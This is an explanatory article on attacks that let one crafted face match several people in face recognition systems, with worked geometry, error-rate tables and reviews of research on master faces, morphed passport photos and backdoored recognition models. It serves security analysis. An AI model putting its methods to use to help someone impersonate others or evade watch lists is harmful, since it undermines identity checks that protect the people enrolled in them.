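# Security of face recognition against attacks on groups of identities

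## How does a face recognition system decide, and what does it mean to attack a group?

Face recognition systems automatically compare photographs of faces to establish who someone is. Phones use them to unlock, banks use them to check customers, and border gates use them to compare a traveller with a passport. In most current systems, a neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system treats two photographs as showing the same person when their lists are close enough. On the usual accuracy test, good models get more than 99% of these decisions right.

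Most research on fooling face recognition systems concerns one attacker and one victim. In an attack on a group of identities, one crafted face, or a small set of them, matches several people. That face might open any of a dozen staff accounts, or let two people share one passport. Whether the attack works depends on how the system measures similarity between faces and how much similarity it requires for a match.

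### From photograph to decision

Suppose an employee logs in to a staff portal with a selfie, and the portal holds a photograph from the employee's first day. A face detector, usually a neural network such as MTCNN or RetinaFace, finds the face in the selfie and draws a box around it. If it finds no face, the process stops, so a crafted image has to look enough like a face to get past the detector. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) includes this condition in its definition of an attack.

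The next step is alignment. Software locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates and scales the cropped image until they sit in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential model from Google researchers, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors.

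The aligned crop then goes into the embedding model. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) used a version of FaceNet for its experiments that takes a colour image of 160 by 160 pixels, or 76,800 numbers, and outputs 512 numbers, called the embedding. Most systems scale the embedding to length one, so every face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere, here in 512 dimensions.

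At enrolment, the employee's first day, the portal computed an embedding v and stored it. It now compares v with the embedding u of the selfie by their cosine similarity:

s = u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₅₁₂v₅₁₂

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The portal accepts the selfie if s is at least the threshold t. Some researchers instead measure the straight-line distance d between the two points, which is equivalent because s = 1 − d²/2 for embeddings of length one. Nazari and colleagues ran FaceNet with a maximum distance of about 1.055, which corresponds to a cosine threshold of about 0.44, or an angle of about 64 degrees.

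In *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019) examined three other models and found that photographs of the same person are typically 40 to 60 degrees apart, while photographs of different people are about 90 degrees apart. The threshold has to fall between the two, so an angle as wide as 64 degrees can still count as "the same person".

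Training produces this separation. FaceNet learned from triplets of photographs: an anchor, a second photograph of the same person, and a third of someone else. Training adjusts the network until the anchor is closer to the second photograph than to the third by a set margin. The later models ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace use an angular margin. Each person in the training data has a reference direction on the sphere, and the network has to place that person's photographs closer to their own direction than to anyone else's by a margin. ArcFace adds the margin to the angle, CosFace subtracts it from the cosine, and AdaFace varies it with image quality. Nazari's *Pairwise Accuracy Is Not Security* describes both approaches as drawing one person's photographs together and pushing different people apart. Neither approach constrains the empty regions of the sphere between people, where a crafted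 face can land.

### Two kinds of error

Engineers test a system on two kinds of image pairs. A genuine pair is two images of the same person, and an impostor pair is two images of different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it wrongly rejects. Many papers call these rates the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate.

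Raising the threshold t lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. Suppose five genuine pairs have similarities of 0.81, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.35, and five impostor pairs have similarities of 0.41, 0.22, 0.09, 0.02 and −0.08. With t at 0.30, the system accepts every genuine pair but also the impostor pair at 0.41, so the FNMR is 0% and the FMR is 20%. With t at 0.50, it rejects every impostor pair but also the genuine pairs at 0.47 and 0.35, so the FMR falls to 0% and the FNMR rises to 40%. No threshold brings both rates to zero here, because the impostor pair at 0.41 is more similar than the genuine pair at 0.35.

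Real measurements follow the same pattern. Andrews and colleagues tested their three models on about 152,000 web photographs that vary widely in pose, lighting and quality. The table gives the share of genuine pairs each model rejected at five thresholds, from strict to lax.

| FMR | FNMR, SENet (128 numbers) | FNMR, SENet (256 numbers) | FNMR, LightCNN (256 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 38.6% |
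| 0.01% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 24.8% |
| 0.1% | 17.0% | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| 1% | 8.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.2% |

Guidelines from Frontex, the European border agency, recommend a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% for automated border gates. How many more genuine pairs a stricter threshold rejects depends on the model. Nazari compared two thresholds that both aimed at an FMR of 0.1%, one rounded to be stricter and the other to be laxer. FaceNet rejected 12.0% of genuine pairs at the stricter threshold and 6.5% at the laxer one. For ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace, the difference was at most 0.10 percentage points. The photographs were hard and the models are old, so these rejection rates are a poor guide to those of a modern gate with good lighting.

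The right balance depends on the use. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an article from the US standards agency NIST, suggests that a good setting for a phone might let a random stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and turn the owner away once in 100,000.

Unlocking a phone is an example of verification, in which the system compares a face with one claimed identity. In identification, the system searches for a face among everyone enrolled, as when police look for a suspect in a database. A false match is more likely in a search because the system compares the face with many people. If each comparison were independent and had a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, a search through 10,000 strangers would produce at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. Real search systems do more than repeat single comparisons, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019)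 uses separate terms for their error rates, the false positive and false negative identification rates. Still, a threshold that suits a phone would produce frequent false matches in a large database.

The FMR also serves as a measure of security. The weakest attacker considered in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the zero-effort impostor, who simply presents an ordinary photograph of another person. If the test pairs resemble the real population, one try succeeds with a probability equal to the FMR. At an FMR of 0.1%, ten tries with ten different faces have about a 1% chance of success. Systems usually cap the number of tries, often at a few tens or fewer. A crafted face is useful to an attacker only if it gives a better chance of success than ordinary photographs do in the same number of tries.

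### The Labeled Faces in the Wild test

The accuracy figure researchers quote most often comes from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 collection of news photographs. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, by Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, reports that the collection holds 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Of these people, 1,680 appear at least twice. The other 4,069 appear only once, so they can be used in impostor pairs but not in genuine ones.

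The test consists of 6,000 pairs in ten subsets, or folds, each with 300 genuine and 300 impostor pairs. No person appears in more than one fold. For a genuine pair, the creators drew a person at random from those with two or more photographs, then drew two of that person's photographs. For an impostor pair, they drew two people at random and one photograph of each. A researcher sets the threshold on nine folds, counts the correct decisions on the tenth, and repeats this until every fold has been tested once. The system must decide each test pair independently of the others. The reported accuracy is the mean of the ten results, with a standard error equal to their standard deviation divided by √10.

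An accuracy of 99.65%, which Nazari measured for CosFace in one configuration, thus means 21 wrong decisions out of 6,000.

Huang and colleagues expected researchers to train on LFW's own photographs. Modern models learn from far larger labelled collections, and Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) created a category for them in an update with the same main title, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. This category allows any outside training data as long as nobody in it appears in the test. The update also renamed the task from "pair matching" to "face verification". LFW's impostor pairs are random strangers, none of them trying to pass for anyone else. Its creators say on the Labeled Faces in the Wild home page that they did not publish it for vetting commercial products.

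### Ways to attack a group

An attacker can interfere with the face at the camera, the photograph on file, or the model that compares them. Attacks also differ in whether they target particular people and how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can compute exactly how each change to an image moves its embedding. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, such as a similarity score or a yes-or-no answer.

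Nazari and colleagues use the example of a staff portal to explain why anyone would want to impersonate several people at once. An outsider has photographs of the employees but does not know which of them hold the access rights that matter, so they look for one image that the portal would accept as any employee in the group. To do this, they need a covering point, which is a point x on the sphere with x · eᵢ ≥ t for the embedding eᵢ of every person in the group. They then have to solve the separate problem of finding a picture that the model maps to x or very near it. The attacker needs a photograph of each target and control over the image they submit, and Nazari and colleagues also assume white-box access. The attacker does not need to alter the portal's records.

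In another attack the false image sits in the records and the face at the camera is real. Andrews and colleagues describe a person A who wants to enter a building without revealing who they are, and an accomplice B who has every right to be there. The two prepare a photograph that resembles both of them, and B submits it for an entry pass. The clerk sees a fair likeness of B and files it under B's name. From then on A can walk up to the gate with an unaltered face and enter as B. The attack works only if the stored image m satisfies two conditions:

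s(A at the gate, m) ≥ t and s(B at the gate, m) ≥ t

The pair make m before either gate photograph is taken, so they have to work from earlier pictures and hope that changes in hair, age and lighting do not shift the embeddings too far. They need control over the enrolled photograph and B's cooperation. They may not need the model, since morphing (blending two aligned photographs) requires no face recognition software. The other methods that Andrews and colleagues tried do require a model, though it can be different from the one under attack.

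Zehavi and colleagues think attackers often cannot realistically control the stored image in security-sensitive settings, because watch lists draw on curated government photographs and passports are hard to forge. Their reasoning is good in the case of watch lists but weaker for passports, because if the applicant supplies the photograph, the state prints it on a genuine document and no forgery is needed.

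An attacker may also have no list of targets. For example, someone who finds a phone on a train does not know whose it is and gets only a few tries to unlock it. Researchers have built master faces for this case, which are designed to match as many people in a population as possible. The attacker needs a large sample of ordinary faces, such as a public research collection, to learn where embeddings cluster, plus some access to the model or one like it. Paik and colleagues assume an attacker who does not have the model, its threshold or any picture of the victim, but who can buy the commercial recognition service that the target system runs on and send it as many pictures as they can pay for. The phone example comes from Nazari and colleagues, who assume that the attacker can feed an image straight into the phone's software. They leave the harder attack, holding a printed face up to the camera,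 to later work.

The natural measure of success here is coverage, the share of people whom at least one of the attacker's faces matches. For a set S of enrolled faces and a set X of attack faces,

coverage = |{e in S : s(x, e) ≥ t for some x in X}| / |S|

Ordinary faces give a baseline. At an FMR of 0.1%, nine random photographs should cover at most about 0.9% of a population of strangers.

In the last case, the attacker changes the model rather than the photographs. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir imagine an attacker who downloads a public face recognition model, alters it so that it errs only on chosen people, and uploads it as an improved version, which someone else then installs. The attacker needs a few photographs of the chosen people and a way to get the altered file into use, but doesn't need to know who else the system will enrol or have access to the system afterwards. The chosen people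 need no disguise or particular lighting.

The alteration comes in two forms. Let M̂(a, b) be 1 when the altered model matches images a and b, and 0 when it does not. With merged classes, M̂ is almost always 1 for images of two chosen people, so either of them could cross a border on the other's genuine passport. With a shattered class, M̂ is almost always 0 for two different images of the same chosen person, so airport cameras searching for that person fail to find them. In both forms, the attacker also wants results for everyone else to stay practically the same, so that ordinary accuracy measurements don't reveal the alteration.

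### MatchSet and DodgeSet

Nazari and colleagues bring attacks with crafted faces under one definition. The attacker chooses two sets of face images that have no image in common. The MatchSet contains the people whom the attacker wants to pass for. The DodgeSet contains the people for whom the system must not mistake the attacker. The attacker then produces one or more attack faces, X = {x₁, …, xₙ}, each of which has to get past the face detector. With the original distances converted to similarities, each attack face x has two sets of its own:

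Mₓ = {m in MatchSet : s(x, m) ≥ t}

Dₓ = {d in DodgeSet : s(x, d) ≥ t}

The attack makes the union of all the Mₓ as large as possible and the union of all the Dₓ as small as possible.

Each set can hold nobody, one person or several, which gives nine combinations. With one person in the MatchSet and nobody in the DodgeSet, the result is ordinary impersonation. With an empty MatchSet and the attacker's own face in the DodgeSet, it is dodging, the usual way to hide from recognition. A very large MatchSet and an empty DodgeSet give the master face attack. (The formal definition requires at least one image in the MatchSet, which would rule out pure dodging. The rest of the paper treats an empty MatchSet as allowed.)

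An attacker may also want to dodge several people at once. Nazari and colleagues cite a news story about a company that allegedly used face recognition to keep a lawyer out of its venues because the lawyer's firm represented clients suing the company. This lawyer would want to avoid matching their own photograph or those of colleagues who might be on the same list. If a building admits staff and alerts the police to wanted people, an attacker would put staff in the MatchSet and wanted people in the DodgeSet. The two goals can conflict, and the definition doesn't specify how many extra matches would justify the risk of one alarm.

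Because the definition uses the union of all matches, ten attack faces that each match a different person score the same as one face that matches all ten. This fits the found phone example, where the attacker can try several faces in turn. The strict form of the staff portal example requires a single face x whose Mₓ is the entire MatchSet. Nazari later made this stricter requirement a separate test of whether one embedding can meet the threshold for every member of a small, randomly chosen group.

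The shared pass photograph also fits the definition, although Nazari and colleagues wrote it with faces shown to the camera in mind. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so an image that matches both A and B will match them whether it is shown to the camera or stored on file. The altered model does not fit, because under the definition the model is fixed and only the attack images can vary.

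## Why can one face match several unrelated people?

A system with threshold t accepts every point within an angle θ = arccos t of an enrolled embedding. These points form a circular cap on the sphere around each enrolled person's embedding. Any point where the caps of all a group's members overlap is a covering point, which matches every member. At commonly used thresholds, the caps are so wide that those of two strangers almost always overlap.

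### The midpoint between two strangers

Andrews and colleagues explain the overlap through the point halfway between two embeddings a and b. To find it, add them and scale the sum back to length one:

m = (a + b) / ‖a + b‖

Strangers' embeddings are about 90° apart. The sum of two such unit vectors has length √2, so their normalized midpoint m has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them. This corresponds to an angle of 45°, so m is about as close to each stranger as another photograph of that stranger, which would be 40° to 60° away. A threshold strict enough to reject m would also reject many pairs of photographs of the same person.

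The pattern held for all the stranger pairs they examined. They halved the angles between strangers and compared the results with the threshold for an FMR of 0.1%. For all three of their models, every halved angle fell inside the threshold, both for varied web photographs and for frontal portraits from a controlled collection.

A face whose embedding lies midway between those of two strangers can match both. The angles between strangers' embeddings cluster tightly around 90°, and an operator who wants few false matches sets the threshold at the lower edge of that cluster. The midpoint is only about 45° from each stranger, well within the threshold. If strangers' angles varied more, the operator would need a much smaller threshold angle to reach the same false match rate, and fewer midpoints would match.

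Angles between random directions bunch around 90° in any space with many dimensions. If the sphere is turned so that one of two random directions, v, points along the first axis, its cosine similarity with the other, u, is the first coordinate of u. The squares of the d coordinates of u add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 512 dimensions that is 0.044, or about 2.5°. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) gives the matching result for angles and traces it to Émile Borel. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) work out how the smallest and largest angles behave when there are many vectors in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*.

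Andrews and colleagues mistakenly give the standard deviation as 1/d. They also give the measured spread of their models as about 2/d, which would be 0.9° for embeddings of 128 numbers. That is less than the 5° spread of purely random directions, and it is impossible for unit-length embeddings that average 90° apart. They probably meant 2/√d, or about 10°. Their argument still holds with this correction, because halving the angles also halves their spread, and midpoints at 45° ± 5° still pass.

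### One threshold angle or two

A face recognition system tells two strangers apart if the angle between their embeddings is greater than the match threshold, θ. But if that angle is 2θ or less, the midpoint between the embeddings is within θ of both, so a face whose embedding lies there would match both people. Accuracy tests check that strangers are more than θ apart, so a system can pass them and still leave pairs within 2θ for an attacker to exploit.

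At the thresholds of current models, no large group of people could meet the two-angle condition. Nazari reports a strict threshold for ArcFace of cosine 0.359, or 69°, so strangers would have to be more than 138° apart. The squared length of the sum of N unit vectors is N plus the sum of the cosines of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and it cannot be negative. The average cosine between N people is therefore at least −1/(N − 1). For three people the minimum is −0.5, so they cannot all be more than 120° apart, whatever the number of dimensions. At this threshold, a system could therefore enrol at most two people before some pair had a covering point.

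For a large population, −1/(N − 1) is close to zero, so no model can achieve an average separation much above 90°. Preventing one face from matching two people that far apart would require 2θ to be less than 90°. The threshold would then need θ below 45°, or t above 0.71, which would reject most genuine pairs.

Better separation between strangers doesn't solve the problem. Andrews and colleagues point out that training methods with an angular margin make the embeddings of two random people more likely to be at right angles, so their midpoint is almost certain to be 45° from each. Drawing photographs of the same person closer together would help, because the operator could then use a smaller threshold angle. The researchers suggest that training should separate genuine pairs from these midpoints instead of from ordinary strangers.

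### Groups of more than two

Andrews and colleagues stop at two people. The following calculation extends their argument to larger groups and does not come from their paper.

Let e₁, …, e_N be the embeddings of N people, all at right angles to one another. Their sum has length √N, so the covering candidate is

m = (e₁ + … + e_N) / √N

and its cosine with each person is m · eⱼ = 1/√N. For two people this is 0.71, for four 0.50, and for nine 0.33. No other point does better. The squared cosines between any point on the sphere and N perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/N. A covering point therefore exists exactly when 1/√N ≥ t, or

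N ≤ 1/t²

Nazari's strict thresholds produced no false matches in the LFW test, while the lax ones accepted about 0.3% of impostor pairs. The table converts his distances to cosines and gives the largest number of unrelated people with mutually perpendicular embeddings that one point can match.

| Model | Strict threshold t | Largest N | Lax threshold t | Largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.359 (69°) | 7 | 0.229 (77°) | 19 |
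| CosFace | 0.359 (69°) | 7 | 0.204 (78°) | 24 |
| AdaFace-IR101 | 0.310 (72°) | 10 | 0.188 (79°) | 28 |
| AdaFace-ViT | 0.316 (72°) | 10 | 0.217 (77°) | 21 |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 0.541 (57°) | 3 | 0.492 (61°) | 4 |

Wide caps are enough to explain why Nazari's small-group test found a covering point for nearly every random group of two to four people, in every model in the table except FaceNet. Nazari instead takes the result as evidence of dense regions where many unrelated identities crowd together, because he expects that in a well-separated space no point should cover more than one person. However, seven people at right angles to each other would share a covering point under ArcFace's strict threshold. Under FaceNet's, at most three such people can share one, so a group of four needs some resemblance between its members.

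More dimensions do not by themselves reduce the number of people one face can match. Suppose a model spread faces perfectly evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions. One in a thousand pairs of strangers would have a cosine above 0.137 (3.09 standard deviations), so an operator aiming for an FMR of 0.1% could set the threshold angle as wide as 82°. One point could then cover 53 people. With 128 dimensions, the same FMR would require a cosine of 0.273, and the largest group would be 13. The attacker benefits because the even spread lets the operator use a looser threshold.

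Real models don't spread their embeddings evenly. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reports attacks that succeeded more often against two other models than against the model used to prepare them. It suggests that this happened because the embeddings of those two models lie closer to a subspace, a flat slice of the full space with fewer dimensions. Uneven spread places some strangers' embeddings close together, which requires a stricter threshold but also creates groups that are easier to cover.

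### Groups whose members resemble each other

Let c be the cosine similarity between any two members of the group, the same for every pair. The squared length of the sum is now N + N(N − 1)c, and the cosine between the scaled sum and each member becomes

m · eⱼ = √((1 + (N − 1)c) / N)

Setting this to at least t and solving for N gives

N ≤ (1 − c) / (t² − c), if c < t²

When c = 0, this equals the earlier limit of 1/t². As c rises towards t², the denominator shrinks and the limit grows without bound. If c is at least t², there is no limit, because the cosine never falls below √c, however large the group.

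| Model, strict threshold | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.10 | No limit from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CosFace | 7 | 12 | 30 | c = 0.129 |
| AdaFace-IR101 | 10 | 20 | no limit | c = 0.096 |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 3 | 3 | 4 | c = 0.293 |

A cosine of 0.129 is an angle of about 83°. With ArcFace, one face can match at most seven people whose embeddings are 90° apart, but any number of people whose embeddings are 83° apart. ArcFace would still tell every pair of them apart, because 83° is 14° above its threshold for a match.

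In real groups, some pairs resemble each other more than others, but the formula still gives an upper limit if c is the average cosine over all pairs. The cosines between a point x and the group's members average to x · ē, where ē is the plain average of their embeddings. This average cannot exceed the length of ē, and the lowest cosine cannot exceed the average. A single face that matches hundreds of people must therefore match a set whose average pairwise cosine is at least roughly t². A group of four hundred thus needs one of Nazari's dense regions to share a covering point, though a group of four does not.

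An uneven group may fall short of the limit, and the scaled sum may no longer be its best covering point. For example, a group might contain nine people whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.2 with each other, and a tenth whose embedding is at right angles to the rest. The scaled sum has a cosine of 0.53 with each of the nine but only 0.20 with the tenth, who fails ArcFace's strict threshold. A sum that gives the tenth person more weight has a cosine of 0.47 with all ten. In general, the highest cosine that one point can reach with every member of a group equals the shortest distance from the centre of the sphere to any weighted average of the group's embeddings, using non-negative weights that add up to 1.

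For random strangers, c is tiny. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) reports average distances on LFW for five models. These distances imply a c between 0.004 and 0.007 for the four models with angular losses. For FaceNet, c is about 0.05, close to the 0.057 that would let four people share a covering point at Nazari's strict threshold. One face can therefore match four people on FaceNet if their embeddings have only about the mild resemblance that is average for that model.

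### Attributes that bring embeddings together

The group an attacker targets is rarely a random sample of people. The staff of one company or the residents of one town may share an age range, sex or ethnic background, and these shared attributes affect c.

Leroy and colleagues tested 40 attributes, such as "male", "bald" and "smiling", on photographs of 1,965 celebrities. For each attribute, they compared the embedding distances between people who share it with the distances between people who do not. The two sets of distances differed for a large majority of the attributes. Permanent attributes, like sex, had more effect than temporary ones, like a smile, and attributes generally mattered more in FaceNet than in ArcFace. However, the two sets of distances overlapped, and no attribute split the embeddings into separate clusters.

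Studies of demographic bias show which groups shift towards higher similarity:

- *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) compared 333 people with one another using commercial algorithms and found higher scores between strangers of the same race and gender.
- *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that ArcFace gives pairs of different women higher scores than pairs of different men, among Caucasian, African American and Asian people alike.
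- *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) found higher cosine similarities within its African group than within its Caucasian group, among women than among men, and at both ends of the age range.

A team drawn from one of these groups should therefore be easier to cover than a random team of the same size, so testing on random strangers from LFW would understate the risk to that team.

One proposed cause is that some groups' faces vary in fewer ways. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. It took fewer of these directions to account for the same share of the variation in the women's images than in the men's. When the researchers picked men's images with similarly low variation, the similarity scores between different men moved closer to those between different women. This result supports the explanation,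 which the paper presents as a conjecture.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, conjecture that the embeddings of people who share an attribute include a subsphere, the part of the embedding sphere that lies in a k-dimensional subspace. To check this, they ran PCA on the embeddings of photographs labelled male, female, White or Black, mixed the resulting directions in varying proportions, and used an image generator to draw the face for each mixture. The faces kept the attribute, which is suggestive evidence for the conjecture. But the generator is designed to draw a plausible face for any embedding, so the pictures don't establish how densely real people's embeddings fill the subsphere.

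Confining a group's embeddings to a subsphere widens the spread of their cosines but does not by itself raise the average c. If the embeddings were distributed evenly around the subsphere, opposite directions would balance and the average cosine would still be zero. The spread would grow from 1/√d to 1/√k. With 128 of 512 dimensions it doubles, from 0.044 to 0.088, so very similar strangers become more common, and an attacker free to choose targets could pick them out. The average rises only if the group sits towards one side of the sphere, and the evidence for that comes from the demographic similarity scores.

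Kim and colleagues' result matters more for what the crafted face can look like. They prove that the squared cosine between a random direction and its nearest point on a k-dimensional subsphere averages k/d. With k = 128 and d = 512, the typical cosine is about 0.5, while many systems have a match threshold of 0.342 or less. A face with a chosen attribute can therefore match a target who lacks it. For example, a woman's face can match a man. Restricting the face to the subsphere makes it harder to match several targets. By the same reasoning as before, a covering point on the subsphere reaches a cosine of about √(k/(dN)) with N random people, so the limit on N falls from 1/t² to k/(dt²). At ArcFace's strict threshold, a quarter of the dimensions is enough for one random target but not quite for two.

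### Photographs that differ from the enrolled ones

So far the attacker has known the enrolled embeddings exactly. Usually they have other photographs of the same people, taken in different light or in a different year. Let pᵢ be the embedding of the attacker's photograph of person i, and let g be its cosine with the enrolled embedding eᵢ. The attacker builds m from the pᵢ. If the group members are otherwise at right angles, only the attacker's photograph of person j contributes to the match with person j:

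m · eⱼ ≈ g/√N

The largest group falls from 1/t² to about

N ≤ (g/t)²

Leroy and colleagues' distances imply a g of 0.63 to 0.72 for the four models with angular losses. These values are probably somewhat high, because their formula includes the zero distance between each photograph and itself in the average. With g = 0.7, the limit at the strict threshold drops from seven people to three for ArcFace and from ten to five for AdaFace-IR101. With g = 0.5, which corresponds to photographs 60° apart, ArcFace's limit is one, so even the midpoint attack on two people would typically fail.

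These limits describe a typical member, and the actual cosines scatter around g/√N. An attack on a group succeeds only if the worst-matched member passes. At the exact limit, about half the members would pass, so the whole group would rarely match. Several photographs of each target would help the attacker, because averaging their embeddings cancels some of the differences in pose and lighting.

Andrews and colleagues' experiment with ideal midpoints shows how much g matters. They computed the midpoint from one photograph of each of two people and compared it with another photograph of each. At an FMR of 0.1%, about 95% of the midpoints matched both people for portraits taken under controlled conditions, and about 40% did for varied web photographs. The midpoints were ideal in both cases, so the difference came from the photographs. Nazari's small-group test, by contrast, has g = 1 because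 it scores a covering point against the same embeddings that the search used to find it.

Pose and image quality lower g the most. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, trained 180 models and measured the average cosine between photographs of the same person. For the same 500 people, adding profile views to frontal ones lowered this average by 2.3 standard deviations. Degrading the images in LFW lowered it by 1.6 standard deviations. In a collection chosen for large age gaps, the range of a person's ages had almost no relation to the average. A frontal, well-lit enrolment photograph makes recognition more reliable, but it also brings the enrolled embedding closer to that of any good portrait of the person an attacker finds online.

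People whose photographs were in the training data may be slightly easier targets. Öztürk and Marcel found that these people's embeddings form tighter clusters than those of people outside the training data, which means a higher g. The gap narrows as the training set grows. For models trained on 100,000 people, the best single measure ranked a random person from the training set above a random person outside it 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

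The effects of c and g combine. If the attacker's photograph of one person also has cosine c with the enrolled embeddings of the others, then

m · eⱼ = (g + (N − 1)c) / √(N(1 + (N − 1)c))

For two or three people, g dominates, but as N grows its effect vanishes and the cosine approaches √c, the same value as with perfect knowledge. In a large group of similar people, the covering point depends on what the members have in common and hardly on the details of any one photograph. An attacker can therefore build a master face without photographs of the victims, because a sample of other people from the same dense region gives nearly the same point.

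### The same geometry in binary templates

Some systems convert the embedding into a string of bits, called a binary template, because cryptographic protection is easier to apply to bits. They compare two templates by counting the positions at which their bits differ, called the Hamming distance, and declare a match when this distance is at most ε.

*Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and Thiry-Atighehchi, 2023) defines the counterpart of a covering point, called a (k, ε)-master template. This is a template within distance ε of k distinct templates in the database, where k is here the number of people. It need not belong to anyone enrolled. A near-collision occurs when two enrolled templates are within ε of each other, so either person could pass as the other.

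The one-angle and two-angle conditions carry over to binary templates. Two people's templates are a near-collision if they differ in at most ε bits. The two people can share a master template if their templates differ in at most 2ε bits, because an attacker can start from one template and flip half of the differing bits to get a template within ε bits of both.

Two people can be far more likely to share a master template than to be mistaken for each other. Durbet and colleagues use templates of 128 bits with ε = 30 in some of their numerical examples. Two random templates differ in 64 bits on average. The chance that they differ in at most 30 is about 1 in 1.5 billion, so the system would almost never confuse two people. The chance that they differ in at most 60, which is close enough for one master template to match both, is 27%. For N random templates, Durbet and colleagues prove that the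 probability that one master template matches all of them is between V(ε)^(N−1) and V(2ε)^(N−1), where V(r) is the share of all possible templates within distance r of a given one. With three people and the same settings, the upper bound is about 7%.

These figures assume that every string of bits is equally likely. This is reasonable when the system scrambles each template with a random value (a seed). It is optimistic when the system does not, because the templates then cluster and are easier to cover.

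Gernot and Lacharme (2021), in *Biometric Masterkeys*, tested the idea on faces from LFW. Their system projected each embedding onto 128 random directions, drawn from a separate seed for each person, and kept only the signs. Two embeddings at an angle of θ then differ in about θ/180° of the bits. The system accepted a match when fewer than 51 bits differed, which corresponds to an angle below roughly 70°, close to the strict thresholds of the angular-margin models. Knowing the seeds and the stored templates, the researchers searched for one embedding that would match as many people as possible. The best one matched 21 people in a set of 100, and the best for a set of 158 matched 24. At that threshold the system wrongly accepted about 1.9% of ordinary impostor pairs, so an ordinary face would match about two people in a hundred.

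If embeddings were perpendicular, one face could match at most eight people at 70°. The search did better partly because it could use whichever people were easiest to match together. The separate random projections also helped by shifting each person's bit distance up or down by five or six, enough to bring some people inside the threshold whose embeddings were outside it.

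## Can one photograph be accepted as each member of a chosen group?

One photograph can usually be accepted as each member of a group of two to four people if the attacker has the model, has the same photographs that the system holds on file, and can submit an image file directly. Attackers with less access have matched two people with one image, but most research on such attackers concerns a single target.

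### The joint-threshold test

The main evidence on small groups comes from Nazari, who drew N people at random from LFW, with one photograph each, and searched for a single embedding that matched all of them. Nazari tested six models, which were ArcFace, CosFace, two versions of AdaFace and two of FaceNet. N ranged from 2 to 40, with five random groups at each size. The test used the study's strictest configuration, with faces aligned by the RetinaFace detector and a threshold that had produced no false matches on LFW.

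The search scores candidate points mainly by how many members they match, keeps the best ones and varies them to produce the next round. It also gives a little credit for closeness to the group overall, because the number of matches doesn't change when a point moves nearer to a member it still misses. If a group is widely scattered, a point near its centre may match few members, so Nazari also split each group into as many as five clusters, searched around each one, and scored every result against the whole group. A group's score is the share of its members that the best point matches.

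In all six models, the search nearly always found a point that matched every member of groups of two, three and four. In groups of 40, the best point still matched well over 2.5% of the group (the equivalent of one person). Only five groups of each size were tested, and five successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. But the results for small groups agreed across six models and three group sizes, so they are unlikely to be due to luck.

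A search can also miss covering points that exist, so these results are lower bounds. In the same configuration, Nazari's search for nine master faces matched only 13 to 26 of LFW's 5,749 people on three of the models. If almost any four people share a covering point, nine points can match at least 36 people, more than the search found.

### Overlap without dense regions

Nazari describes 1/N as the theoretical maximum for a perfect model and compares the results with it. If no two people's matching regions overlap, a point can match at most one of the N people. Nazari takes coverage above 1/N as evidence of dense regions. Nazari (2026) calls the result "a model-level property, not an evaluation artifact" on the project page *Masterface Attacks*.

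The 1/N ceiling assumes that people's matching regions do not overlap, which accurate verification does not require. At ArcFace's strict threshold, at least two of any three people have overlapping regions, so any model with this threshold would exceed 1/N in large groups, however evenly it spread its faces.

A fairer baseline is a group whose embeddings are all at right angles to one another. One point can match at most 1/t² of these people, which gives the following best possible coverage at Nazari's strict thresholds:

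| Baseline | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazari's ceiling, 1/N | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Right angles, ArcFace and CosFace | 100% | 70% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Right angles, both AdaFace models | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Right angles, FaceNet (CASIA) | 75% | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |

Right angles alone account for the small-group results in every model in the table except FaceNet, where a full match at N = 4 also needs a mild resemblance between members. (Nazari gives no threshold for the second FaceNet model.)

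Coverage above 1/N at N = 40 is not evidence of dense regions either. For ArcFace, coverage would have to be clearly above 17.5% to count as evidence. A small excess over that figure could be chance, because the search can use whichever of the 40 people are easiest to match with one photograph.

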